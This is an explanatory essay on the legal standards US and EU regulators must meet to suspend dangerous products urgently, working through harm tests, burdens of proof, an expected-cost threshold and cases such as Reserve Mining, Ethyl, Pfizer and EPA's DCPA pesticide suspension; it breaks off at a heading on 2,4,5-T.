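# Legal standards of proof for emergency suspension of dangerous products and activities

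## What a regulator must show before halting something in use

An emergency suspension order halts a product or activity immediately, before the full hearing that would normally come first. US federal officials can use such orders, or similar powers, against pesticides, medicines, drug trials, consumer products, nuclear reactors, aircraft and mines. Congress created these powers separately and in different words, so no single legal threshold covers them all. Under all of them, officials must decide whether a danger is real while the evidence is still incomplete.

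Regulators have to decide early because full hearings are slow. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cannot permanently take a registered pesticide off the market until the company that holds the registration has had the chance to have a formal hearing. EPA (2024) estimated that this proceeding can last several years if the company contests the case, in a news release announcing the emergency suspension of DCPA, a weedkiller used on broccoli and onions. The agency had concluded that exposure during pregnancy could disturb the fetus's thyroid hormones, with possible lifelong effects on the brain. In its suspension order (Federal Register, 2024), EPA assumed that a cancellation hearing would take at least 18 months, which is twice the length of a pregnancy.

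Halting a product can also do harm. EPA found in the same order that growers of bok choy, collards and kale had few other herbicides and could face significant extra expense. A regulator can therefore err by suspending something that was safe enough or by leaving something dangerous in use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026), the Supreme Court treats standards of proof as choices about how much risk of error society will accept. In an emergency, choosing a standard also means choosing which of these two errors to risk.

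### Four rules inside one "threshold"

Lawyers and officials often argue over whether the evidence met "the threshold", a term that covers four separate rules. A change to any of them can reverse the outcome of a case.

The harm test sets how likely, serious and imminent a danger the agency must show. For pesticides the test is an "imminent hazard", which exists mainly when continued use during the cancellation proceedings "would be likely to result in unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The standard of proof is how strongly the evidence must support the facts that the harm test requires. Lawyers tend to use "the burden of proof" for two different burdens. The side with the burden of going forward must produce evidence first, or lose the point. The side with the burden of persuasion must convince the decision-maker once all the evidence is in. The standard of review is how closely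 a court re-examines the agency's decision.

Suppose several cordless heaters of the same model, which runs on a lithium battery, have caught fire. The agency's laboratory concludes that every heater shares a design flaw and that dozens more owners will suffer serious burns within 18 months. The maker's laboratory traces the fires to one bad batch, which the maker has already collected, and expects no more fires. The agency issues an emergency order, and the maker sues. The judge finds the two laboratories' reports equally convincing, so she puts the chance of a design flaw at exactly one in two.

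Suppose that the agency must show that the heater is likely to cause serious burns before a full hearing could end. It must show this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not; it carries the burden of persuasion; and the judge decides the facts afresh. The order falls. She cannot say that the flaw is more likely than not, and without the flaw there will be no burns. Now change one rule at a time and leave the evidence alone:

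- Relax the harm test to "a substantial risk of serious burns". The judge has no doubt that an even chance of a flaw in every heater is a substantial risk, and the order stands. (She has to count her doubt about the flaw as part of the risk. Another judge might demand proof of the flaw first, so drafters should settle the point in the text.)
- Lower the standard of proof to one that reliable and substantial evidence can satisfy without tipping the scales. One competent laboratory report is enough, and the order stands.
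- Move the burden of persuasion to the maker, who must now show that there is no design flaw. The maker cannot get past even odds either. The order stands.
- Limit the judge to deciding whether a reasonable mind could accept the agency's finding. She need not agree with it, and the order stands.

Any of the four changes would save this order, but they would affect other cases differently, so an official who wants "a lower threshold" should know which one he wants. A looser harm test lets the agency halt products that pose smaller risks, including products whose risks nobody disputes. A lower standard of proof lets it act on weaker evidence, whatever level of danger the law requires. Moving the burden of persuasion matters mainly when the evidence is close. Deferential review makes any agency decision harder to overturn, so it also helps a company that has persuaded the agency to leave a product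 alone.

The burden of going forward matters when one side has filed nothing, so it makes no difference to the heater, where both sides filed reports. Agencies allocate this burden in opposite ways. At a pesticide suspension hearing, under the eCFR's *General Rules of Practice for Expedited Hearings*, whoever wants the suspension must present a case first, but the ultimate burden of persuasion rests on whoever defends the registration. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) reverses this. The recipient of an order that takes effect at once must first file evidence against it, and the agency's staff must then persuade the presiding officer that the order should stay in force.

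The nuclear arrangement is closer to the general American rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs most federal agencies, "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof" unless another statute provides otherwise. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court held that this means the burden of persuasion, so a party seeking an award loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The Department of Labor had been awarding benefits to injured workers in such cases. Pesticides are an exception because a registration is a licence, and EPA and the courts require whoever wants to obtain or keep the licence to justify it. This is a considerable advantage to the agency when the company controls the missing data. The decisive thyroid study of DCPA was due at EPA in January 2016, but the manufacturer did not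 submit it until August 2022.

### The ladder of standards

American courts have developed most of their standards of proof in criminal cases, where the government needs more evidence to take more severe action. The Congressional Research Service ranks these standards from the lowest, a mere hunch, which does not justify any action. For example, the Supreme Court rejected an airport stop based on two travellers carrying similar bags, standing apart in line and glancing at each other, even though the officer later found cocaine.

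Reasonable suspicion requires "specific and articulable facts" and permits an officer to pat down someone's outer clothing for a weapon. Probable cause, which permits an arrest, requires a "fair probability" of criminal activity. The next standard up is preponderance of the evidence, followed by clear and convincing evidence, which requires a party to show that a fact is highly probable, not just slightly more likely than not. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the highest standard, is required for criminal convictions and is not used to suspend a product.

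Two standards from outside criminal trials fall between reasonable suspicion and preponderance of the evidence. One is "reasonable grounds to believe", which requires an official to have an objective factual basis for the belief. It is close to probable cause, which the Supreme Court has described as a reasonable ground for belief of guilt. The other is "adequate evidence", which the nuclear regulator uses for immediate orders. This evidence must be reliable, probative and substantial, but it need not show that a fact is more likely than not to be true.

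Courts mostly decline to assign percentages to standards of proof other than preponderance, which any probability above 50 percent satisfies. In the Supreme Court's *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police had found cocaine behind the back-seat armrest of a car with three men in it, and arrested all three when none would say whose it was. The Court upheld the arrest, inferring that any or all of the men could have known of the drugs. It did not calculate the chance that the drugs belonged to each man, which would have been one in three if they had exactly one owner and nothing showed which man it was. It called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". An agency that sets its threshold at 30 percent is therefore making its own policy choice, with little case law to support the figure.

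When Congress has not set a standard of proof, courts in ordinary civil lawsuits use preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously confirmed this in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay, reasoning that this standard makes the two sides share the risk of error about equally. The Court listed three situations that call for a higher standard: a statute sets one, the Constitution requires one, or the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as taking away citizenship.

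A company whose only product has been halted seems to have a weak argument that it belongs in the third group. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the securities regulator had barred a mutual fund manager for life from working with investment advisers, and he argued that so heavy a sanction required clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court's majority disagreed because it read the Administrative Procedure Act as setting preponderance as the standard for formal agency hearings. Justice Powell dissented, noting that many criminal penalties are far lighter than the loss of a profession. Steadman had raised no constitutional claim, so the case does not settle what due process might require. But if preponderance is enough to end a career, it is hard to see why a temporary halt to a product should need more.

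A regulator may need less proof for an emergency order than *Steadman* requires. The rule in that case applies to decisions that follow a formal hearing on the record. An emergency order comes before any hearing, so Congress and the agencies can set a lower standard for it, as the nuclear regulator has done.

### "Substantial evidence" and its two meanings

"Substantial evidence" is usually a standard of review that an agency can easily meet. The term causes confusion because it sounds like a demanding standard of proof. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Supreme Court majority defined it as "more than a mere scintilla" and said the bar "is not high". The case concerned a disability claim that depended on an expert's estimate that the economy had 240,000 jobs of one suitable kind and 120,000 of another. The expert had declined to hand over the private surveys behind her figures. The Court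 held that her refusal did not automatically disqualify her testimony, and that judges should consider each record as a whole.

The phrase "substantial evidence" also appears in the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that governs how agencies decide cases. The Supreme Court held in *Steadman* that the phrase there sets a standard of proof, which is preponderance of the evidence. Agencies have confused this standard with the weaker test that courts use to review someone else's findings. In *Francis J. Charlton, Appellant, v. Federal Trade Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1976), the Federal Trade Commission had applied the weaker test to its own findings when it disciplined a lawyer, requiring what it described as less than the weight of the evidence.

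The Act's full phrase is "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence", which the Supreme Court reads as preponderance of the evidence. In 2005, the nuclear regulator's hearing board used the same three adjectives to define adequate evidence, but added that the evidence need not be preponderant. Both usages are current, so an order that copies the adjectives without stating which meaning applies leaves the standard of proof unclear.

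### Refusing, suspending and withdrawing

Regulators can keep a product from the public at three points, and what they must show differs at each. The first is before anyone uses it, when they can refuse permission. A company that wants to sell a new pesticide must show that it will not generally cause unreasonable adverse effects, or the product stays off the market. Nobody is exposed during the review, so the agency does not need emergency powers. Most consumer products can be sold without permission, so their regulator first learns of a danger when the product is already in people's homes.

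Withdrawal permanently removes something already in use, after a full hearing on all the risks and benefits. Suspension covers the period before that hearing ends. The D.C. Circuit, in a passage that EPA quotes in the DCPA order, described the function of suspension as "a preliminary assessment of evidence, and probabilities". EPA compares an emergency order to a temporary restraining order, which a judge may grant while still considering whether to issue a longer-lasting injunction.

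A regulator may suspend a pesticide on more preliminary evidence than it would need for cancellation, but courts have required the danger to be more likely, more immediate and more severe. A pesticide that causes slow, moderate harm may therefore deserve cancellation without qualifying for suspension.

An interim order can also end the matter. EPA suspended DCPA on 6 August 2024. On 28 August, EPA (2024) announced that it would open public comment the next day on a voluntary cancellation.

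### The usual order of steps

Most emergency powers follow the same five steps. An official finds that the harm test is met, then issues an order. The order takes effect immediately, which the Supreme Court's due-process cases allow when the danger is pressing. A prompt hearing follows, often limited to whether the emergency is real. A final decision then keeps, changes or lifts the suspension.

Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension*, EPA may issue an emergency order suspending a pesticide before it notifies the company. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must begin within another five days unless both sides agree to wait. The presiding officer has ten days after the evidence closes to recommend a result, and the final order is due seven days after that. The suspension stays in force throughout, but the emergency order expires if EPA has not started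 cancellation proceedings within 90 days of issuing it. The company may also go straight to a federal district court, which decides only whether the order was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or procedurally improper. The lawsuit does not pause the order unless the judge orders it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects its presiding officers to rule on a challenge to an order's immediate effect within about 15 days, usually based on written filings alone. In both systems, the government acts first on incomplete evidence, and in return the company gets an early chance to contest it.

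The main US regimes compare as follows. "None named" means that Congress left the standard of proof for agencies and courts to work out.

| What stops | Who decides | Harm test, in the words of the statute or rule | Standard of proof | When the hearing comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide | EPA Administrator | "imminent hazard", plus an "emergency" | None named | After the order |
| Drug trial | Food and Drug Administration | "unreasonable risk to the safety of the subjects" | None named | No formal hearing first |
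| Approved medicine | Secretary of Health and Human Services | "imminent hazard to the public health" | None named | After the order, expedited |
| Consumer product | Federal district court, at the request of the Consumer Product Safety Commission | "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe injury | None named | In court, on the agency's suit |
| Nuclear reactor | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | "public health, safety, or interest" | Adequate evidence | After the order |
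| Aircraft | Federal Aviation Administration | "emergency" related to "safety in air commerce" | None named | After the order, on appeal |
| Mine | Federal mine inspector | "imminent danger" | None named | After the order |

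## Deciding how likely and how serious the harm must be

Most of Congress's harm tests for emergency powers name a kind of danger, such as an "imminent hazard" or an "unreasonable risk", but give no probability, so the official applying the test must decide how likely the danger has to be. The official can start by comparing the harm of suspending something safe with the harm of allowing something dangerous to continue. American judges reasoned in much the same way in two pollution cases of the 1970s. European courts weigh similar factors but first require some scientific evidence.

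### The expected-cost rule

Suppose that halting a product costs H whether or not the product is dangerous. H includes lost sales, idle workers and customers who go without. If the regulator leaves the product in use and the danger is real, the harm costs L. If the danger is not real, leaving it in use costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Halting then costs H for certain, and not halting costs p × L on average. Halting is cheaper on average when

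p × L > H, which is the same as p > H/L.

If halting the product costs H = 10 and leaving a dangerous product in use costs L = 100, in millions of dollars or any other unit, the threshold for a halt is a 10 percent probability of danger. At a probability of 20 percent, leaving the product in use costs 20 on average, while the halt costs only 10. At 5 percent, leaving it in use costs 5 on average, so the halt is not worth it. If L rises to 1,000 and H stays at 10, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

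"More likely than not" is the right threshold only when the two possible errors cause equal losses. A mistaken halt causes a needless loss of H. Missing a real danger causes a loss of L but avoids the loss from halting, so the net loss is L − H. These losses are equal when L is twice H, which makes the threshold, H/L, one half.

| H | L | Cost of a mistaken halt | Net cost of a missed danger | Halt when p exceeds |
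|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 1% |

An official who waits until harm is more likely than not is treating that harm as only twice as bad as the suspension. That may be right for a product that stains carpets, but it is hard to defend for one that may kill people and has close substitutes. If the harm would be only slightly worse than the suspension, the same reasoning raises the threshold, and the official should be nearly certain before acting.

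The loss L should include only the harm that the halt would prevent. If half the owners of a dangerous heater would ignore the order, it prevents only half the loss, and the threshold doubles. An emergency order also covers only the period before the full hearing ends, so later harm should be considered in the decision on permanent withdrawal.

### Kaplan and his critics

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this kind of reasoning to trials in 1968. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, he argued that a verdict should reflect an expected-utility calculation, and that this assumption explains several features of criminal justice. A juror who thinks convicting an innocent person is nine times worse than acquitting a guilty one should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 90 percent. In an ordinary civil suit, the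 two errors are about equally bad, so the standard is preponderance of the evidence.

One objection in the same teaching notes is that perhaps jurors should try to find the truth, not to maximise utility. This seems a serious problem for Kaplan's account of criminal verdicts, because convicting someone means declaring that they did something. The objection has less force against an emergency order, because the official who signs one declares only that a risk is too high to run while the hearing goes on.

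Kaplow (2024) argues that likelihood ratios, which doctors and businesses use far more than lawyers do, can clarify many legal standards. A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable the evidence would be if the product were dangerous than if it were safe. Multiplying the odds of danger before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Suppose one in a hundred models of a certain type of heater has a deadly defect, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. If the threshold for suspension is a 10 percent probability of a defect, or odds of 1 to 9, the regulator needs evidence that is eleven times more probable if this model is defective than if it is not.

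The expected-cost rule sets how probable the danger must be, but it does not require any evidence about the particular product. With L at 1,000, the threshold is 1 percent, and every heater of that type meets it before any has been tested. A legal standard also needs to require evidence about the particular product.

### Reserve Mining: one risk and two remedies

Reserve Mining Company processed low-grade iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and discharged about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. Duluth and several other towns drank water from the lake. In 1973, the federal government and its allies argued that the plant was releasing asbestos-like fibres into the water and air, which turned a lawsuit about ordinary water pollution into one about cancer. A federal trial judge heard more than 100 witnesses over 139 days. On 20 April 1974, he ordered the discharges to stop immediately,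 which meant closing the plant. The appeals court suspended his order two days later.

According to the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), scientists knew that workers who had inhaled asbestos died of cancer at three to four times the expected rate. They also knew that some of Reserve's fibres were indistinguishable from amosite, a form of asbestos, and that the air in Silver Bay contained significantly more fibres than the air in St. Paul.

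Nobody knew how many fibres the residents were inhaling, whether short fibres, which made up most of the discharge, caused disease, or whether swallowing asbestos was harmful. The trial judge had ordered a study of tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years, and it found virtually no fibres from the plant. Before the results came in, the plaintiffs' main medical witness had said that such a finding would lead him to conclude that there was no danger so far. Afterwards the plaintiffs argued that the samples were too small to be conclusive. The appeals judges gave the study some weight, mainly as evidence against an imminent hazard. The absence of a cancer outbreak proved little, because asbestos cancers take at least 20 years to develop and the plant had opened in 1955.

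Arnold Brown, the principal expert appointed by the trial judge, testified that he could not predict that anyone in Silver Bay would get cancer, but that as a physician he thought a known human carcinogen should not be in the drinking water. The Eighth Circuit largely followed him. It found that harm was not "more likely than not" but still ordered Reserve to end the discharges because a reasonable medical theory pointed to a risk of cancer.

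The appeals court also held that the trial judge had abused his discretion by closing the plant at once. Reserve employed 3,367 people in 1970 and produced about 12 percent of the country's iron ore. It had told the court it would spend $243 million to put the waste on land and control its air emissions. The judges gave Reserve a reasonable time to convert, or a year to wind down if Minnesota finally refused it an acceptable site. They required faster action on the air emissions, where the evidence of harm was stronger.

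The court used no formula, but its two rulings fit the expected-cost rule well. The probability and seriousness of cancer were the same in both. A gradual conversion cost much less than a sudden closure, so a probability below one half justified the conversion but not the closure. A regulator should likewise work out a separate threshold for each order it is considering, because a partial restriction or a deadline has a lower H than a full halt.

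The reasoning for allowing time to convert is less secure. The delay makes sense if a year or two of extra exposure adds little risk, but in summarizing the science, the court itself noted significantly more cancer among asbestos factory workers employed for less than three months. Those workers' exposure was far heavier than Duluth's, so the comparison is loose, but the judges did not estimate how much harm the extra exposure might cause.

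According to EBSCO, studies begun in 1973 failed to confirm that the water posed a serious threat. An immediate closure to protect the water would therefore probably have been a mistake, though early studies could easily miss cancers that take so long to appear.

### Ethyl: what "endanger" means

The D.C. Circuit faced a similar problem with leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed EPA to control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973, EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Makers of lead additives sued, and a three-judge panel struck down the regulation two to one. The full court reheard the case and upheld the regulation five to four.

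In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 1976), the two sides agreed that lead is toxic in high concentrations, that people absorb it from the air, and that petrol engines produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. They disagreed about how much this lead mattered, since people also took in lead from food and many children took it in from old paint. EPA treated 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as a warning level, half the level that the Public Health Service regarded as unequivocal poisoning. To show that airborne lead pushed people towards the warning level, EPA combined theoretical calculations, population studies and two clinical experiments. Even together, the population studies might not have been enough, but the experiments and the calculations produced similar estimates.

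Ethyl Corporation argued that the harm must at least be "probable". Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, refused to tie danger to any fixed probability. He reasoned that the public could be in danger from "a lesser risk of a greater harm", or from a greater risk of a lesser one. He read *Reserve Mining* as showing that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". This is the expected-cost rule with H held constant, where doubling L halves the threshold H/L.

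Much of the agreement between the two courts comes from one judge's reasoning. Judge Wright dissented when the panel struck down the regulation. The Eighth Circuit borrowed from his dissent, and Wright then cited the Eighth Circuit to support his majority opinion.

Wright's definition of danger in *Ethyl* also leaves out H and uses only probability and severity, although he noted in EPA's favour that it had chosen a gradual reduction over a ban. The majority was also deferring to an agency. It asked only whether EPA's decision had a rational basis, and remarked that it might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead on health grounds. *Reserve Mining* is better evidence that judges will weigh probability against cost themselves, because the Eighth Circuit was choosing the remedy in that case.

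Neither case upheld an immediate halt, and *Reserve Mining* overturned one. The Eighth Circuit said that "endangering" implies a lower risk than "imminent and substantial endangerment", a phrase Congress had used in later amendments to the same water pollution law. An agency acting under an "imminent hazard" test can cite these cases to argue that the more severe the harm, the less likely it needs to be, but the agency must still show that the danger is close at hand.

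In both cases, the sliding threshold is part of the harm test, not the standard of proof. A statute could sensibly require an agency to show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the probability of serious harm is at least 10 percent. A drafter who lowers the harm threshold to 10 percent and also relaxes the standard of proof has reduced the agency's burden twice, perhaps without meaning to. Wright allowed EPA to rely on trends, imperfect data and suspected links between facts, but not to act on "hunches or wild guesses".

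### The precautionary principle in Europe

European Union law addresses similar questions through the precautionary principle. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, describe it as grounds for governments to act against harm that could be severe or permanent when the science is too uncertain for them to analyse the risks, or the costs and benefits, in full. The principle therefore applies in the cases where H, L and p are hardest to estimate.

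Article 7 of the EU's General Food Law (2002) applies the precautionary principle to food. Authorities must first assess the available information. If they identify a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists, they may adopt provisional measures while they wait for better evidence. Article 7 sets no minimum probability of harm. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than necessary, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time.

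The leading case on how much evidence of harm is needed concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU's Council withdrew its authorisation because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, which made the drug, challenged the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99) and asked for the ban to be suspended until the case was decided. A judge refused in 1999. According to a press release from the European Court of Justice, he did so because he could not rule out the transfer of resistance, and the consequences for human medicine would be very serious.

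The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002. According to the case commentary *Precautionary Principle*, the court held that authorities do not need conclusive scientific evidence that the risk is real, but may not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), adds that authorities may not aim for "zero risk". Nobody can prove that a product carries no risk at all, so if an imagined harm were enough, an authority could ban anything. The *Pfizer* test also requires some evidence about the product itself, which the expected-cost rule did not require in the heater example.

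European law sets a higher standard when a product is already authorised. The Commission authorised MON 810, a genetically modified maize, in 1998. In April 2013, Italy submitted studies and asked the Commission to prohibit cultivation of the maize as an emergency measure. The Commission saw no urgent need, but Italy banned cultivation in July. In September, the European Food Safety Authority reported that the studies contained no new scientific evidence to justify the measure. Italian prosecutors charged Giorgio Fidenato and two other growers with planting the maize, and their trial court asked whether the precautionary principle alone could justify the ban.

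In *Fidenato and Others* (2017), the European Court of Justice held that the emergency rule for authorised genetically modified products applies only when it is "evident" that they are likely to pose a "serious risk". The risk must be significant and clearly jeopardise health or the environment, and the authority must establish it with new evidence based on reliable scientific data. If the Commission has not acted, a member state may impose interim measures, but it must meet the same test.

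The court explained the difference from Article 7 by noting that Article 7 covers all food, including products that never required authorisation. Likelihood ratios show why this makes sense. Suppose a competent safety review reduces the chance of a hidden danger from one in 100 to one in 1,000. To reach a 10 percent threshold, new evidence must then be 111 times more probable if the danger exists than if it doesn't, up from 11 times without the review. The argument depends on how good the review was and whether it looked for the danger now in question.

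Corcione (2018) also thinks the ruling reflects the EU's wish to keep full control over scientific risks from genetically modified crops. *Fidenato* is therefore a weaker guide for a regulator that wants to suspend a product it authorised itself. American pesticide law takes almost the opposite approach to authorisation, because the company must keep justifying its registration after EPA grants it.

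### Objections to weighing costs

A regulator can estimate a factory's lost sales, but any monetary value placed on a child's diminished intelligence or a poisoned lake will be arbitrary. Regulators who have a precise figure for some losses may then give too little weight to those they can't quantify. Tribe makes a related argument about legal proceedings in *Trial by Mathematics*. He concludes that lawyers have greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods, and that these methods conflict too deeply with other values for general use, even if they make trials more accurate.

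The objection is right about false precision, but any threshold still compares the losses because it implies a ratio between H and L. "More likely than not" implies that the harm would be twice as bad as the halt. The official also doesn't need to price every loss. If the probability of danger is about 20 percent, she only has to decide whether the harm would be more than five times as bad as the halt. When a deadly product offers only a minor convenience, she can usually decide that without valuing a life. The Eighth Circuit reached its decision without putting a price on cancer. When the two losses are close, the rule will not settle the matter, and the official should say that she is making a value judgment.

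The rule is harder to apply to tiny probabilities of enormous losses. If H is 10 and L is 10 million, it requires the regulator to halt the product at any probability above one in a million. No test of a new product can distinguish two in a million from two in a hundred million, but the rule requires a halt only at the first. Whoever describes the worst catastrophe would win every case, and a regulator who accepted every such story would halt many useful products and activities.

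The best reply is the evidence requirement in *Pfizer* and *Ethyl*. It excludes probabilities that nobody can support, but a 1 percent risk of disaster that rests on failure data should still count. This departs from minimising expected cost, and it means that officials could not act in time against dangers whose first sign is the disaster. A modest evidence requirement still seems justified for a power that officials can use without a hearing. In *Reserve Mining*, studies of heavily exposed workers and conflicting experiments on rats were enough to support an order to end the discharges into the water, but not an immediate closure.

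Halting a useful product can also injure people. Patients may depend on a medicine, as some did on the diabetes drug phenformin, and businesses may depend on an AI system. The union in *Reserve Mining* argued that long unemployment might damage families' health more certainly than the water would, and the judges found this somewhat persuasive. Substitutes can also be dangerous. McGarity (2019), in *MTBE*, describes how the petroleum industry replaced lead with an additive that reduced smog. By the end of the 1990s, the additive had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the country.

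All of these harms belong in H. If they raise H from 10 to 40 while L stays at 100, the threshold rises from 10 to 40 percent. But regulators tend to learn about them late. Congress had partly foreseen this in the Clean Air Act, which barred EPA from prohibiting an additive unless it first found that the likely replacement would not be equally or more dangerous. In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit noted that this duty did not apply on its face, because EPA was reducing lead rather than prohibiting it. The MTBE episode suggests that an agency should name the likely substitute in its order and keep monitoring it. It does not show that EPA should have left lead in petrol, since McGarity identifies five later points at which EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced the damage.

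If stopping an activity and letting it continue can both cause serious harm, precaution seems to forbid both. A rule against taking chances with people's health would have stopped the judges from leaving Reserve's plant open, because of the cancer risk, and from closing it, because unemployment could also harm health. The outcome would then be determined by whoever chose which danger to consider first.

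This is a sound objection to the crudest form of the precautionary principle, but not to a comparison that counts the uncertain harms on both sides. Suppose a halt is certain to cause 10 units of harm and has a 30 percent chance of causing 50 more. Its expected harm is 10 + 15 = 25, so with L at 100 the threshold is 25 percent. Each side then needs evidence for the harm it predicts. The review that Article 7 requires also helps, because a regulator can lift a provisional halt when better evidence arrives but cannot reverse a cancer. That advantage disappears if the halt would bankrupt the only manufacturer, in which case H should include the permanent loss of the product.

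## Suspending a pesticide

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) comes close to enacting the expected-cost rule. In *Ethyl*, Judge Wright could define danger without considering the losses a halt would cause, but an EPA official who wants to suspend a pesticide must consider them. A pesticide is an imminent hazard if its effects are "unreasonable", which depends partly on its economic and social benefits. The official must compare risks and benefits over the period the Act sets. Judges have upheld one emergency order despite serious doubts about the evidence of harm, and overturned another after finding that EPA had barely considered the benefits, though they accepted its evidence of harm.

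### Four routes off the market

EPA ordinarily removes a pesticide through cancellation. It must normally send the Secretary of Agriculture a draft notice and an analysis of the effect on farming at least 60 days before it notifies the company. It must also consult a scientific panel. According to EPA, the cancellation takes effect about 30 days after the company receives the notice, unless someone affected asks for a hearing. The product stays on sale during the hearing unless EPA suspends it.

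An ordinary suspension is faster. EPA notifies the company of its findings, and the company has five days to request an expedited hearing. If it doesn't, the suspension takes effect and the U.S. Code bars courts from reviewing it. If the company requests a hearing, the product stays on sale until EPA issues a final order. The Act sets deadlines for starting the hearing and for deciding the case afterwards, but doesn't limit how long the hearing can last. EPA took two months to go from notice to final order against the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin in 1974, and almost five months against heptachlor and chlordane in 1975.

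An emergency suspension takes effect before any hearing. Growers and environmental groups can apply to join an ordinary suspension hearing, but after an emergency order they can only file briefs. The hearing rules date from 1973, and as of August 2026 the eCFR showed no amendment since 1992. The Act gives the power to issue emergency orders to the EPA Administrator, but the rules assign it to the agency's Environmental Appeals Board. Administrator Michael Regan signed the DCPA order himself.

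EPA can also suspend a product if the company has not supplied data the agency demanded. It used this power against DCPA a year before the emergency order.

| Route | What EPA must find | On sale during the hearing? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | The pesticide generally causes unreasonable adverse effects | Yes |
| Ordinary suspension | Risks are likely to outweigh benefits before a cancellation hearing could end | Yes |
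| Emergency suspension | The same, and also before a suspension hearing could end | No |
| Suspension for missing data | The company has not supplied the required studies | Yes |

In the DCPA order, EPA assumed that the periods in the table's second column would be about four months for a suspension hearing and 18 months for cancellation. Longer hearings do not automatically favour suspension, because a longer halt also costs growers more. When people will use the product matters more. If nobody will spray until after a suspension hearing could end, an emergency order prevents no exposure, and EPA can hold the hearing first.

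### A hazard without a crisis

Farmers used aldrin and dieldrin mainly to kill insects in the soil of cornfields. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, asked EPA to suspend them in December 1970. EPA started cancellation proceedings in 1971 but twice declined to suspend. It changed its mind in August 1974, a year into the cancellation hearing. By then, better tests had found more dieldrin in food than EPA had expected, and pathologists had re-examined slides from old animal studies. Shell, the only US manufacturer, was also threatening to begin production for the 1975 season.

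In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's suspension of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. Judge Leventhal wrote that an imminent hazard is "not limited to a concept of crisis" and that EPA needs to show only a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the year or two that cancellation would take. Shell, the manufacturer, objected that the evidence came mostly from mice. The pesticides caused cancer in five strains of mice, and a national survey had found dieldrin in more than 96 percent of human fat samples. Human studies were lacking because exposure was so widespread that researchers could not find an unexposed group for comparison. EPA did not have to prove a separate hazard for each crop or region.

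The court's test, whether people will experience serious harm during the proceedings, is hard to apply to cancer because a cancer that begins in that period may not appear for decades. The decision makes sense only if an exposure that cannot be undone counts as the harm. An official drafting an order against a slow-acting product should say that the exposure is the harm. Otherwise, the company can reply that nobody will fall ill before the hearing ends.

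### Who has to persuade

In the heptachlor and chlordane case, the hearing judge recommended against suspension. He was "hesitantly unwilling" to find that the two insecticides were "conclusively" carcinogens in laboratory animals, but acknowledged that the Administrator could make that finding on the same record. Twelve days later the Administrator made that finding and suspended most uses. The D.C. Circuit upheld his decision in November 1976 (*Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, printed in the Environmental Law Reporter in 1977). The court agreed that the hearing judge had erred legally by demanding conclusive proof, and ruled that respectable scientific authority on EPA's side was enough, even if other respectable scientists disagreed.

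Velsicol, the manufacturer, argued that EPA had the burden of proof under the Administrative Procedure Act because EPA wanted the order. The court answered that the Act gave EPA only the burden of going forward. Once EPA had made a prima facie case, meaning one that stands unless the other side rebuts it, Velsicol had to show that its products were safe.

The Supreme Court rejected that reading of the Administrative Procedure Act in its 1994 decision in *Greenwich Collieries*. EPA must now rely on the Act's exception for statutes that provide otherwise, and its DCPA order in the Federal Register cites earlier pesticide decisions and a 1980 Supreme Court footnote in support. EPA is probably right, since companies must prove their case to get a registration in the first place. But the suspension section of the pesticide statute does not assign the burden of persuasion, and the explicit rule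 appears only in EPA's regulations. A company whose evidence is about as good as EPA's therefore has reason to contest who bears the burden.

In both cases, the D.C. Circuit ruled against EPA on one issue, telling it to reconsider its decision to let people keep selling and using existing stocks. For heptachlor and chlordane, EPA had not tried to find out how much was left or whether anyone could collect it.

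### Weak evidence of harm: 2,4,5-T

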